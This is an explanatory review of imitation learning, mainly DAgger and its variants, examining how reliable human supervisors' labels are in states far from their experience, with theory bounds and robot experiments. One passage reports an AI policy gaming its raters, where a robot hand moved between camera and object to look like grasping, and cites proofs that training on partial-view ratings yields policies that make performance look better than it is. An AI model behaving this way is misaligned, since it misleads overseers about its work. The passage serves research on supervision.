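# How Reliable Human Supervisors Are When Asked About Situations Far from Their Experience

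## How a learner comes to ask people about unfamiliar situations

Imitation learning trains a machine from examples of what a person does. Engineers record someone driving a car, flying a drone or folding a shirt, and fit a program that maps what the sensors picked up to what the person did next. The program is the learner, and the rule it learns for choosing actions from inputs is its policy. The person is the supervisor. A state is the situation in which the learner must act, as far as anyone can observe it, and the supervisor's answer for a state (steer left, grip harder) is a label. Roboticists have worked this way since the 1980s, and the people who train chatbots and software agents now use closely related methods. In many of these methods, the learner acts on its own and reaches a state the supervisor never took it to. A person then has to say what it should have done there, and the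 method works only if that person knows.

### From a small mistake to a strange state

A learner that copies a person can end up in situations the person never demonstrated. In *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments*, Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues (2012) taught a small quadrotor to fly through woodland with one cheap camera. It moved forward at a fixed speed, and the learner controlled only left and right. First a pilot flew it by joystick. Pilots swerve early, so most of the recorded examples showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learner made small errors in copying the pilot, and sooner or later it pointed the drone straight at a trunk, closer than the pilot had ever been. It needed to turn hard, but the recordings contained no examples of that. Without an example to copy, it was likely to err again and fly even closer to the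 trunk.

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a learner meets in training and those it meets later. Here the learner's own errors cause the shift, and each error makes further errors more likely. In the worst case, the number of mistakes grows with the square of the length of the task.

More demonstrations do not fix a learner's mistakes in situations the demonstrations leave out. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a program to steer a video-game kart on a track that floats in space and has no barriers. Extra laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were all much alike, and none of them showed how to get back from the edge.

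A learner can sometimes be trained for unfamiliar situations without asking anyone what to do. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA found that recordings of human driving were not enough, because a car that had not learned to recover would "slowly drift off the road". So they added images that showed the car off-centre or at an angle, some from cameras mounted to the left and right and others computed. They labelled each image with the steering, also computed, that would bring the car back to its proper place in two seconds. This works for keeping to a lane, where geometry determines the right answer. Nobody has such a formula for a drone among trees or a half-folded shirt, so a person has to supply the answer.

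### The DAgger loop

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a procedure for doing that, DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Train a first policy on the supervisor's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act under its current policy, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the supervisor for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

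After a number of rounds, the engineers keep the policy that does best on validation. The learner's mistakes determine which questions the supervisor is asked, so the training data come to cover the situations the learner reaches.

The method worked well in the kart game, where the policy no longer fell off the track at all after 15 rounds, each adding one lap of new data. The drone, flying among fake trees in an indoor arena, needed no rescue by the pilot after three rounds. It did less well outdoors in a sparsely wooded park, where it flew about 50 metres on average before a failure, while the pilot had managed over 220.

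*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) tests whether DAgger helps only by adding more labels, using a robot that fetches objects from a cluttered pile. Training on 26,373 labels from runs under the teacher's control gave 66.7% success. Three rounds of DAgger raised the total to 111,555 labels and success to 90.7%. The same number of labels, all from teacher-controlled runs, gave only 78.8%. So about half of the gain depended on labelling states that the learner itself had reached.

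Step 3 adds entries of the form (*s*, π\*(*s*)), where *s* is a state and π\* is the supervisor's policy. This notation assumes that π\* has a value worth copying at every state the learner can reach, including those where the supervisor has never been. Nothing later in the loop checks this assumption. Training minimises the learner's disagreement with π\*, so a learner that reproduces a wrong label gets a perfect score for that state. A validation test that counts disagreement with the supervisor will miss the error too.

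The assumption was close to true in one early experiment, in which Ross and colleagues also trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. Their supervisor was planning software that, unlike any human supervisor, had full access to the game's internal state and could simulate exactly what each action would lead to.

Later work has mostly kept the assumption that the person's corrections are right. In Santana's textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), the expert labels the visited states "with the correct actions". *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a large model that folds cloth with two robot arms and learns from corrections that people make on real robots at the point of failure. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a cloth-folding contest, gives such corrections the highest weight in training, on the grounds that a human correction is "by construction"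 a better action than the policy's usual one. This is probably a safe assumption for laundry, but it depends on the person giving the correction. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), states that adding corrections helps only when they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

Some engineers have replaced the person with another AI system. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, apply the DAgger loop to language models that fix software bugs over many turns, where one early mistake can derail everything after it. A larger language model supplies the label at every turn. Their two small models solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test, almost four points more than the best rival training method achieved with each. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) uses coding agents to supply robot corrections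 because human corrections cost too much to collect at scale. Replacing the person does not settle whether the answers are good to learn from, since *Agentic-Teacher* reports that a corrective program can succeed at the task without making good training material.

### New to the learner, new to the supervisor

Papers on imitation learning usually call a state unfamiliar when the learner's training data contain nothing like it. But whether the supervisor can answer depends on the supervisor's own experience. A state is unfamiliar to a person when it differs from those in which they have practised and seen the results. A state can therefore be unfamiliar to the learner but familiar to the supervisor, or the reverse.

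| | Routine for the supervisor | New to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine for the learner** | Keeping to a lane on a dry road | The leg movements of a walking robot after long practice in simulation |
| **New to the learner** | A skid, with a driving instructor who teaches skid control | A drone heading for a trunk, closer than its pilot has ever flown |

DAgger suits cases like the skid, where the learner has no examples and the instructor has hundreds, so each answer teaches the learner something the instructor already knows. Mario stuck against an obstacle is the same kind of case if the supervisor is a human player. The planner's demonstrations never included it, since the planner always jumped early, but everyone who has played the game has been stuck against a wall.

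With the walking robot, the machine may have the advantage over a human supervisor. Gao and colleagues describe training thousands of simulated robots at once on a graded course of terrain, so stumbling on rough ground is familiar to the resulting policy. A person who has never controlled four legs could easily make the policy worse by correcting it.

A drone near the trunk is a new situation for both, though not in every respect. The pilots found it easy to say whether the drone should go left or right, but hard to say by how much. Unfamiliarity can make one part of an answer unreliable while another part stays reliable, and a study that reports a single figure for accuracy may not show the difference.

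Some variants of DAgger ask a person only when the learner's own models disagree about what to do. That disagreement can show that a situation belongs in the bottom row of the table, but not which column it belongs in.

### Why an answer can be wrong

The simplest reason a supervisor may be unreliable is that they have no relevant experience and have to extrapolate. This can happen even in a familiar task, if the question comes in unfamiliar terms. Liu (2021) points out in a bachelor's thesis, *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics based on Simulations*, that the teacher of a robot arm may have to give corrections as a torque for each joint. People who pour water attend to the cup and hardly at all to their arm, so even long experience of pouring gives them no practice at specifying torques.

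A second reason is the lack of outcome feedback, which is information about whether the supervisor's earlier answers were right. DAgger in its basic form provides none, because while the learner is flying, the software records the pilot's commands without carrying them out. If the pilot signals a hard right, the drone continues under its own policy, and nobody finds out whether a hard right would have cleared the tree. A pilot could label thousands of frames this way without getting any better at it. Ross and colleagues saw this effect in the forest, where pilots who could not feel the drone respond often turned too hard, and a learner that copied those turns could quickly get worse. *ReNeg and Backseat Driver* (Beck and Littman, 2019) describes the same difficulty with cars, where it is hard to know the correct action without driving.

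The pilots' excess tended in one direction, so it is a systematic error, and more labels only reinforce it. Random errors, which are independent from one answer to the next, tend to cancel as the data grow. Some of the errors Liu describes may be random, as when a person meets the same state twice and answers differently.

A supervisor may also have too little information or time. When the drone suddenly swung towards a tree, the pilot reacted late and the label was attached to the wrong frame, so Ross and colleagues let pilots label a recording at a third of normal speed. Pilots often could not distinguish small branches from the background in the low-resolution picture. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) reports that constantly switching control between expert and policy also causes oscillations, during which experts struggle to give useful corrections.

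Another kind of error is the vigilance failure, in which a person's attention lapses and they miss a problem they are able to recognise. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey of training by human ratings, lists boredom, fading attention and time pressure among the causes of simple mistakes, and adds that raters paid per item have a reason to hurry.

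Finally, training can shape the output to win approval. The survey describes an experiment in which people rated two-dimensional pictures of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, which looked the same as grasping in the picture, even to raters who knew what a grasp is. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study the general case, in which evaluators see only part of what happened. They prove that, under certain conditions, training on such ratings is guaranteed to produce policies that make their performance look better than it is, overdo the display of effort to make an impression, or both.

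Only the first two reasons, missing experience and missing outcome feedback, concern how reliable people are far from what they know. The other three can make a supervisor unreliable even in familiar situations. They call for different remedies, such as a rest break or a sharper camera, which don't help someone who has never learned the answer.

Most studies mix several of these difficulties, and the forest flights are a typical example. The pilot had to label strange states in real time, from a poor picture, without seeing what the commands would do. Ross and colleagues slowed the replay and drew a line on the screen to show roughly where the current command would take the drone, and the labels improved. This suggests that much of the difficulty had little to do with the states being strange, but they give no figures for label quality, so we can't tell how much. Their data also over-represent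 easier cases, because the pilot could take over or force a landing before a crash, which removed many of the moments when labelling would have been hardest.

### From robot actions to the work of AI models

People who rate or approve the work of AI models are in much the same position as the pilot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers sample outputs from a model, ask people which of two they prefer, train a second model to predict those preferences, and then train the first to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Here the state is a request together with the model's output, and the label is a verdict rather than an action. The model's outputs change as it is trained, so developers who collect new ratings are asking people to judge the newest behaviour based on experience with older behaviour. People who approve a software agent's actions one step at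 a time do a similar job. These cases differ from the drone's in two ways. First, a verdict is often easier to give than a demonstration, so developers can ask people about work they could not have done themselves. Those people may lack both the relevant experience and any way to find out later whether they were right. Second, RLHF rewards a model for whatever its raters approve, whereas nothing in the drone's training rewarded it for looking safe to the pilot. An error in a rating study may therefore come from the rater's inexperience, the polish of the output, or both.

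## What learning theory guarantees when the supervisor is wrong

The paper that introduced DAgger also proves how well a policy trained with DAgger will do compared with one that only copies demonstrations. The proofs hold even for a bad supervisor because they compare the learner with the supervisor, not with the right answer. The supervisor's competence does affect the results, but through a term that is easy to overlook.

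### The bounds for copying and for DAgger

Ross and colleagues consider a task of *T* steps. At each step the learner is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*, which has a cost *C*(*s*, *a*) between 0 and 1. The simplest cost is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. *J*(π) is the expected total cost of following a policy π for the whole task, so *J*(π\*) is the expected total cost if the supervisor is in control throughout. The learner's average loss, ε, is either how often its action differs from the supervisor's or a substitute measure that is never smaller.

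For a learner that copies demonstrations, ε covers only the states the supervisor visits, and

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²ε.

One factor of *T* arises because the learner can make its first mistake at any step. The other arises because that mistake may lead it into situations the demonstrations didn't cover, where it can get every remaining step wrong. On some problems, a learner that copies demonstrations does perform this badly.

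For DAgger the bound is

*J*(π̂) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uT*ε_N + a constant.

Here *N* is the number of rounds, and π̂ is the best of the policies trained in them. ε_N is the lowest average loss that any single policy available to the learner could achieve on the states visited across all *N* rounds. The new quantity, *u*, is the most that one departure from the supervisor's action can add to the total cost if the supervisor takes over immediately after and finishes the task.

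Suppose that *T* is 100 and that ε and ε_N are both 1%. The copying bound then allows 100 additional mistakes, one at every step, so it guarantees nothing. If *u* is 2, the DAgger bound allows two additional mistakes plus the constant.

The linear growth can be proved by comparing runs in which the learner acts for the first few steps and the supervisor does the rest. In the first run, the supervisor takes every step. Each later run gives the learner one more step, until the learner takes them all. Each handover changes the action only if the two disagree, which happens with probability ε on average, and a disagreement adds at most *u* to the total loss. There are *T* handovers, so the learner's total loss exceeds the supervisor's by at most *uT*ε.

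The DAgger theorem requires either a bounded, strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) or a training method with "no regret", meaning that its average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If the supervisor shares control during data collection, the supervisor's share must shrink quickly. The number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to *uT* if each round has unlimited practice runs, and with *u*²*T*² if runs are limited. For *u* = 2 and *T* = 100, the limited case needs roughly 40,000 rounds. The kart needed 15, so DAgger can work far better than the theorem guarantees.

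### Where the supervisor's competence comes in

Throughout, the loss counts differences from the label. If the cost *C* also counts differences from the label, then *u* is at most 1, *J*(π\*) is zero, and the theorem guarantees only that the learner will seldom disagree with its supervisor. If *C* measures something else, such as crashes, the theorem guarantees a result close to *J*(π\*), even if *J*(π\*) is high. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) explicitly allows the expert to be any policy, not necessarily an optimal one.

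*J*(π\*) also measures the supervisor's cost under favourable conditions, because they control the task throughout and so mostly stay in situations they know. A pilot who flies cleanly through a wood has a low *J*(π\*) but may not know what to do a metre from a tree trunk.

That ignorance enters the bound through *u*. Ross and colleagues explain that *u* stays small if the supervisor can recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, returning to the kind of state they would have been in anyway. Otherwise, one mistake may spoil the rest of the task. Then *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with the square of the task length. So DAgger's theoretical advantage assumes that the supervisor knows what to do after the learner has gone wrong, which is the ability in doubt.

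An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Take a task of 100 steps, 10 of them in states that are unfamiliar to the supervisor. The labels are wrong 2% of the time in familiar states and 40% of the time in unfamiliar ones, and the learner reproduces every label exactly. Its loss is zero. The expected number of wrong actions is

90 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.40 = 1.8 + 4.0 = 5.8,

so a tenth of the steps produces more than two thirds of the errors. Now let the learner spend 30 steps in unfamiliar states. The total rises to 70 × 0.02 + 30 × 0.40 = 13.4, although the supervisor has become no worse at anything. An engineer who audits the labels only in familiar states will find 2% errors both times.

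The calculation is probably too optimistic, since it fixes the number of unfamiliar steps in advance. In a real task, a wrong action in an unfamiliar state often leads to a state that is even less familiar.

### When more answers help

Whether more labels would reduce that 40% depends on the kind of error. Suppose several people independently choose between braking and not braking, and the majority decides. The table shows how often the majority is wrong.

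| Number of answers | Each wrong 30% of the time | Each wrong 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 5 | 16% | 68% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |
| 101 | under 0.01% | 98% |

The errors in the first column are random and cancel out. Those in the second favour the wrong action, so each additional answer makes the group more certain of it, and asking a single person would have been better.

A study that reports only average accuracy in unfamiliar situations does not show whether majority voting would reduce the error. If each answer has an independent 40% chance of being wrong in every unfamiliar state, taking the majority of 25 answers per state reduces the error rate to about 15%. But the average error rate is also 40% if everyone is right in six states out of ten and wrong in the other four, and in that case voting changes nothing.

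With DAgger, the supervisor rarely labels exactly the same state twice. But DAgger fits one policy to many similar states, which has much the same effect as a vote. The policy tends to follow the most common label among nearby states, as with the forest pilots' hard turns.

Systematic errors are also harder to notice than random ones. Gao and colleagues point out that DAgger's bounds depend on the loss achievable at the states the learner visits. Random errors raise that loss, because no policy can match answers that keep changing. But a policy can fit consistently wrong answers as easily as consistently right ones, so systematic errors leave the loss low. An engineer watching the training curves would therefore notice random errors sooner.

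Asking the same person again does not correct an error they make every time. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, distinguish errors that occur independently each time a question is asked from persistent errors, where the same question always gets the same answer. Repeating the question works against independent errors, such as when random interference garbles a correct reply. Against persistent errors, the learner has to compare answers to different but related questions, which may reveal the wrong one.

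### Noisy supervisors in long tasks

Theorists have revised the comparison between copying and DAgger since 2011. Foster and colleagues show that the quadratic growth comes partly from how earlier work measured and analysed the loss. Suppose the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly and trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving a low probability to the expert's action. Then, if the expert is deterministic, the copying learner's shortfall relative to the expert also grows only linearly with task length. Without further assumptions, asking the expert questions along the way cannot improve on that. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled to make tasks of different lengths comparable, longer tasks did not make the copying learner worse relative to its expert.

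That result requires demonstrations without errors. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who, at each step, has probability η of taking an action drawn from some noise distribution instead of the intended one. The learner aims to do as well as the expert would without these errors. If the learner only copies, the number of demonstrations it needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − η)^(*T*+2), which is exponential in the task length *T*. For 100 steps, this factor is about 3 when η is 1%, about 190 when it is 5%, and about 46,000 when it is 10%. A learner that asks about the states it reaches itself needs a number of rounds that grows only with *T*².

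A slip in a demonstration affects every later step. If each step has a 10% chance of a slip, only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000 contains none. When the learner acts and the supervisor only labels, a wrong label doesn't change the next state, so each label is new evidence and most labels are correct. This argument for DAgger-style questioning with fallible supervisors is stronger than the original one.

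In one of their experiments, the researchers trained a small language model on school mathematics with a larger model as its teacher, whose output they had made so random that it solved none of the test problems. With one version of their method, the small model still learned to solve some of them, while with copying and the standard interactive methods it solved none. A teacher that fails at the whole task can still tend to favor the right choice at each step.

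In another experiment, students learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing out the intermediate results. The teacher made an error 20% of the time at each step and produced only noise once an error had occurred. Copying the teacher failed, and so did the usual form of on-policy distillation, a relative of DAgger for language models in which the teacher scores text the student has written. The new method reached perfect accuracy. The main difference was that its student always wrote the most probable next step, whereas in the usual form the student samples at random. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that sampling leads the student into flawed partial solutions, where the teacher's feedback is less useful. If that is right, it can help to keep the learner out of states its supervisor can't judge, rather than ask the supervisor about as many of them as possible.

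Their theory, unlike this experiment, assumes one slip rate for all states. If nobody knows the rate or the form of the noise, the learner can't in general work out what the expert intended. To get round this, Sriraman and colleagues assume that there is one intended action in each state, that a slip lands on any particular action with probability at most ρ, and that η(1 + ρ) is less than 1. The last condition makes the intended action the most common one, because it appears at least 1 − η of the time and any particular wrong action appears at most ηρ of the time. When there are two options and every slip lands on the wrong one, ρ is 1 and η must be below one half, the same dividing line as in the table of majorities. Typing errors scattered over thousands of possible words satisfy the condition easily, even at high rates, but it fails when most supervisors share a misconception about a kind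 of state none of them has seen.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) reports a practical version of the problem. One existing method for learning from demonstrators of mixed quality assumes that most demonstrations are optimal. In tests where at least half were not, the method became less reliable at identifying which demonstrations to trust.

### Questions that people cannot answer

Some learning methods choose their own questions, and the most useful question for the learner may be one that no person can answer well. Lang and Baum encountered this problem in 1992 when they tried to train a neural network to recognise handwritten digits. Their algorithm generated images for people to label. According to Angluin and colleagues, a typical image was a random-looking blur halfway between a 5 and a 7. People labelled the images very inconsistently, and the attempt failed.

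The algorithm asked because it needed to find the boundary between fives and sevens, and a clear 5 would have taught it little. Balcan, Beygelzimer and Langford (2006), in *Agnostic Active Learning*, call most methods of this kind "noise seeking" because the most informative examples are typically also the most error-prone. They illustrate this with a binary search for a threshold on a line. Ten correct answers locate the threshold to within a thousandth of the line's length, whereas randomly chosen points would require about a thousand labels. But if the first answer is wrong, the search discards the half that contains the threshold, and nine correct answers then lead it to the edge of the wrong half.

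Balcan and colleagues designed an algorithm that tolerates errors of any form by ruling out a hypothesis only when a batch of answers shows that it is worse than another. This doesn't solve the problem of wrong supervisors, because the algorithm looks for the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. If the labels are consistently wrong in some region, the best rule by this measure is wrong there too.

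It is unclear whether unfamiliarity caused Lang and Baum's failure. Nobody has practice at reading blurs between digits, but such a blur may also have no right answer. Angluin and colleagues take the second view and reason that if a person can't classify an image, it doesn't matter how the trained system classifies it. That seems fair for digits, but not for a drone heading for a tree trunk, where the correct turn exists whether or not the pilot knows it and the result matters a great deal.

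DAgger queries the supervisor about states the learner reaches, so those states can at least occur. Some variants select among them. Gao and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, which queries the supervisor in states that are novel to the learner or where it estimates a low chance of success. This saves the supervisor's time, but it also concentrates the queries in states where a supervisor with experience similar to the learner's would be least reliable.

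### Supervisors who can say "I don't know"

Most theories of learning by asking questions require the supervisor to answer every time, but some let the person abstain. Angluin and colleagues compare two imperfect supervisors who answer yes-or-no questions about examples. One sometimes says "I don't know" but is otherwise always right, and the other sometimes gives wrong answers without warning. In both cases an adversary, rather than chance, picks the examples that go wrong, up to a limit.

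Abstentions are easier for a learner to handle than wrong answers. Any class of rules that can be learned efficiently despite wrong answers can also be learned efficiently despite abstentions. Whether the reverse is true was left open, but for at least one class of rules, wrong answers can make the number of questions grow disproportionately. Most of these results also assume a second source of information that never errs. The learner may propose a complete rule, and somebody either confirms it or gives an example on which it fails. In practice, that person has to notice every remaining mistake, which supervisors in unfamiliar territory usually can't do.

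Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) show in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* that abstentions can be informative. In the simplest version of their problem, the correct label changes from 0 to 1 at an unknown point on a line, and the labeller may answer 0, answer 1 or abstain. They assume that the labeller abstains more often closer to this boundary, and that the answers given are wrong at most half the time. The algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the boundary and repeatedly queries the labeller at the interval's midpoint and two quarter points. If the labeller abstains clearly more often at the midpoint than at the left quarter point, the boundary must be nearer the midpoint, so the algorithm drops the leftmost quarter. It can find the boundary this way from abstentions alone.

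Letting a labeller abstain can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. Yan and colleagues compare a labeller who always answers, and is close to guessing near the boundary, with one who abstains there and never answers wrongly. In a simple case where the boundary is a point on a line, locating it to within 0.01 takes on the order of 10,000 questions with the first labeller and 100 with the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. This reduction requires the abstention rate to rise noticeably towards the boundary. If someone abstains 68% of the time across a whole stretch of the line, their abstentions don't help locate the boundary within that stretch.

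The assumption is reasonable for borderline cases, where people can often tell that they are unsure. It may not hold for unfamiliar cases, because a state can lie far from any boundary between two answers and still be unlike anything the supervisor has seen. A supervisor who hesitates over familiar borderline cases but answers strange ones confidently would violate the assumption, and the algorithm could then close in on the wrong place. Letting people abstain helps only to the extent that they recognise what they don't know. *Bayesian Active Learning With Abstention Feedbacks* (2019) relaxes one requirement by adapting to labellers whose abstention rate is unknown beforehand, including people with a blind spot for some topic, but it too relies on them to abstain there rather than guess.

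A supervisor may also improve while answering. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a person who is sorting web pages by whether they are about basketball and comes across one selling basketball jerseys. At first the person says "I don't know", but after several similar pages they settle on a rule and can label every such page from then on. In the model, the person knows the answers in one part of the space of examples and abstains in the rest, which is divided into separate regions. Each new question in an unknown region has a probability β of causing an "epiphany", after which the person labels that whole region correctly.

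The average wait for an epiphany is 1/β questions. The number of extra questions needed for learning grows in proportion to 1/β times roughly the number of unknown regions. If β is 5%, the wait averages 20 questions per region. For 95% confidence of success with a single region, the corresponding term in the bound is about 263. If the unknown region is small enough, the learner can skip the wait and reach the accuracy it needs from the known part alone.

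This model assumes that people abstain rather than guess before the epiphany, and that they are right after it. Both assumptions are plausible for jerseys, because the person is deciding what their own category should include, and no fact about the world can prove them wrong. But a pilot who labels a drone's flight without outcome feedback may well feel, after 20 similar frames, that they have understood the situation, and still be wrong. In that case β measures how quickly people become confident.

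### Checking the supervisor against results

A learner can do better than its supervisor if it has another source of information. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a method that doesn't account for expert error copies the expert's mistakes, and that imitation alone, even if perfect, can only match the expert. It therefore combines imitation with reinforcement learning, which can use rewards from the task to correct those mistakes.

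Results can also show which supervisor to believe. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review, describes MEGA-DAgger, a DAgger variant for several imperfect experts that discards unsafe demonstrations and scores each expert by criteria specific to the scenario. Unlike a majority vote, this scoring can favor an expert who is outnumbered. But someone has to write the right criteria for the scenario, which also takes knowledge of the situation.

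*When and What to Teach* (2026) applies a similar idea to software agents that carry out tasks on websites. Most selective versions of DAgger ask for help when the learner is uncertain. This method uses past outcomes to estimate whether the teacher could solve the current failure, and asks only if the estimate is favourable. It is one of the few designs that try to measure the teacher's ability. However, its estimates are only as good as the record of past outcomes, which contains nothing about kinds of failure the teacher has never faced.

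## Experiments in which people correct robots

*Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment on how well people label a robot's own mistakes. Ten students at Berkeley taught the same robot in two ways. In one, they drove the robot through the task themselves. In the other, they watched video of the robot's own attempts and marked what it should have done, as DAgger requires. The robot did better when the students had only driven it.

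### Driving compared with labelling

The robot was an arm that could only turn at its base and extend or retract. Four red blocks lay together on a table, and the arm had to push one until its centre was at least 10 cm from the centres of the others. A neural network chose each small movement based on a picture from an overhead camera.

The students knew robotics but not the learning methods under test. They watched a trained robot do the task, practised both ways of teaching, and then drove the arm through 20 demonstrations with a game controller. Each student then taught two policies. One learned from 40 more driven demonstrations, and the other from the student's labels on 40 of the robot's own attempts, with retraining halfway. The order of the two methods varied between students. To label an attempt, they watched the video at half speed and used a mouse to show how far the arm should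 have turned and extended. An on-screen overlay showed the size of the movement.

Laskey and colleagues tested each policy on 30 new arrangements of the blocks. After 60 trajectories, the policies taught by driving succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for those taught partly by labelling.

### Why labelling did worse

The result has at least three possible explanations. The robot's errors led to states that required harder manoeuvres, such as backing up or changing direction quickly. The students never saw what effect their answers would have had. They also answered by using a mouse on a video instead of a handheld controller.

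In a follow-up test, five of the students drove the arm through five more demonstrations and then tried to enter the same movements as labels. The correlation between their movements and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for translation, where 1 is a perfect linear match. The students had just driven through these states themselves, so unfamiliarity can't explain the mismatch. It must come from the interface, the lack of visible consequences, or both.

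Correlation is an imperfect measure of label quality. A student who always marked twice the right movement would score 1, even though every label would be too large. If the arm nearly always moved forward at about the same speed, small discrepancies would produce a low correlation, which may partly explain why translation scored worse.

The evidence on recovery states is weaker. Laskey and colleagues compared each policy with trajectories held back from its training data. Policies taught by labelling differed from the student's answer by an average of 3.4 mm and 0.8 degrees, compared with 2.1 mm and 0.5 degrees for those taught by driving. The researchers suggest that corrective movements are more complex and so harder to learn, but inconsistent labels would produce the same gap. To separate these explanations, the students would have had to take the controls in positions where the robot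 had gone wrong.

Purely random mistakes are an unlikely cause. In a simulation, Laskey and colleagues had a program learn to cross a 15-by-15 grid to a goal while avoiding penalty squares, supervised by software that knew the best move. When they replaced 30% of the labels with random ones, both ways of teaching needed more data but still reached the supervisor's performance, at similar rates. This is expected when the best move remains the most common label in every square. The students' errors may have been different, for example if they were biased in one direction or clustered in the hardest states.

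On the same grid, labelling the learner's states clearly worked better than demonstrations when the learner was restricted to simple linear rules, though neither method matched the supervisor. When the learner used decision trees, which can represent much more complicated rules, the two methods did equally well.

### How correct labels can produce a worse policy

Labelling the learner's own states can fail even if every label is correct. Laskey and colleagues prove this with a small example in which each run consists of three choices between left and right. The supervisor always says left at the start. After that, the correct choice is left on the left branch and right on the right branch. The learner is so simple that it can only always go left or always go right. Anyone who chooses left at the start, including the supervisor, ends up on the right branch with a fixed probability, here one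 quarter.

Always going left is the better policy. Its actions differ from the supervisor's twice in each run with a slip and never in other runs, for an average of half a difference per run. Always going right differs from the supervisor's choice once in every run, at the start.

A learner that copies demonstrations finds the better policy if it has enough of them. A demonstration without a slip contains three lefts, and one with a slip contains one left and two rights, so lefts outnumber rights in the long run. A DAgger learner, however, begins with only a few demonstrations. If more than three quarters of them happen to contain slips, rights outnumber lefts and the learner goes right. The supervisor then correctly labels each of its runs "left, right, right", which adds two rights for every left, so rights remain the majority however many runs follow.

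The chance of getting stuck is one in four with a single initial demonstration and less than one in a million with 20, the number used in the student experiment. The theorem proves only that the chance is at least some constant times *e*^(−*m*) for *m* initial demonstrations, so it shows that the failure is possible, not that it is likely. A learner able to go left at the start and right later would also avoid getting stuck. The result is consistent with DAgger's guarantee, which compares the learner with the best available policy on the states the learner visited. On runs that go right, that policy is to go right.

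A second simulation illustrates the same point with a moving object that becomes four times as heavy in one region. Labelling the states the learner visited meant collecting labels from the heavy region too, and the learner, which could use only one linear rule, arrived at a poor compromise between the two regions. The learner did well when trained on demonstrations, which stayed in the light region. The supervisor makes no mistakes in either example, so both concern overly simple learners rather than people.

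### Letting the person take over

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the supervisor see the consequences of each answer. A person watches the learner drive and takes over when it enters a state they judge unsafe. They steer back to safety, and the software records labels only while they are in control.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road, both in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or copying. Their version of DAgger switched control at random between driver and learner, and its results became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time. They suggest that the driver experienced the switching as a lag in the steering and therefore gave worse labels. They did not measure the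 quality of the labels, so this remains a hypothesis.

Their method also gives the person the added task of deciding when to intervene. Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable where people cannot quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react. This limits its use in unfamiliar situations, where danger may be hard to recognise.

In *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), the robot asks for help when a state is new to it or when it predicts it will fail. On a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the resulting policy succeeded in 73 of 100 unaided attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 24 for copying demonstrations. Ten people then each supervised three such robots while playing a memory game. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, compared with 5.1 under HG-DAgger, even though people using HG-DAgger watched the robots continuously and had no game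 to play.

These figures measure the robots' success and the people's workload. Hoque and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may be unreliable in states the supervisor would never have visited, which is one reason they have the supervisor take control instead of asking for labels. But the states the robot selects may be new to the supervisor too.

In simple tasks this may do little harm. When people could help during the ring test, all 20 attempts succeeded. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) is one of the few papers to report the supervisor's own success rate, which was 100% for a proficient operator who took over while a robot was stacking cubes or loading bread into a toaster. But success rate is a lenient measure, because an operator can fumble for several seconds and still finish, and the fumbling goes into the training data.

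*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that predicts both how well it will do alone and how much a person would help. Among states where it does badly, it asks more often when the predicted benefit is larger. In a user study, the robot made fewer requests and more progress per request.

### Keeping the questions within reach

Other methods are designed to avoid putting supervisors in states they can't handle. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) keeps the person in control throughout but adds random disturbances to their commands. The person has to correct for these, so the demonstrations show recovery from small errors. DART sets the size of the disturbances to match the trained robot's predicted errors.

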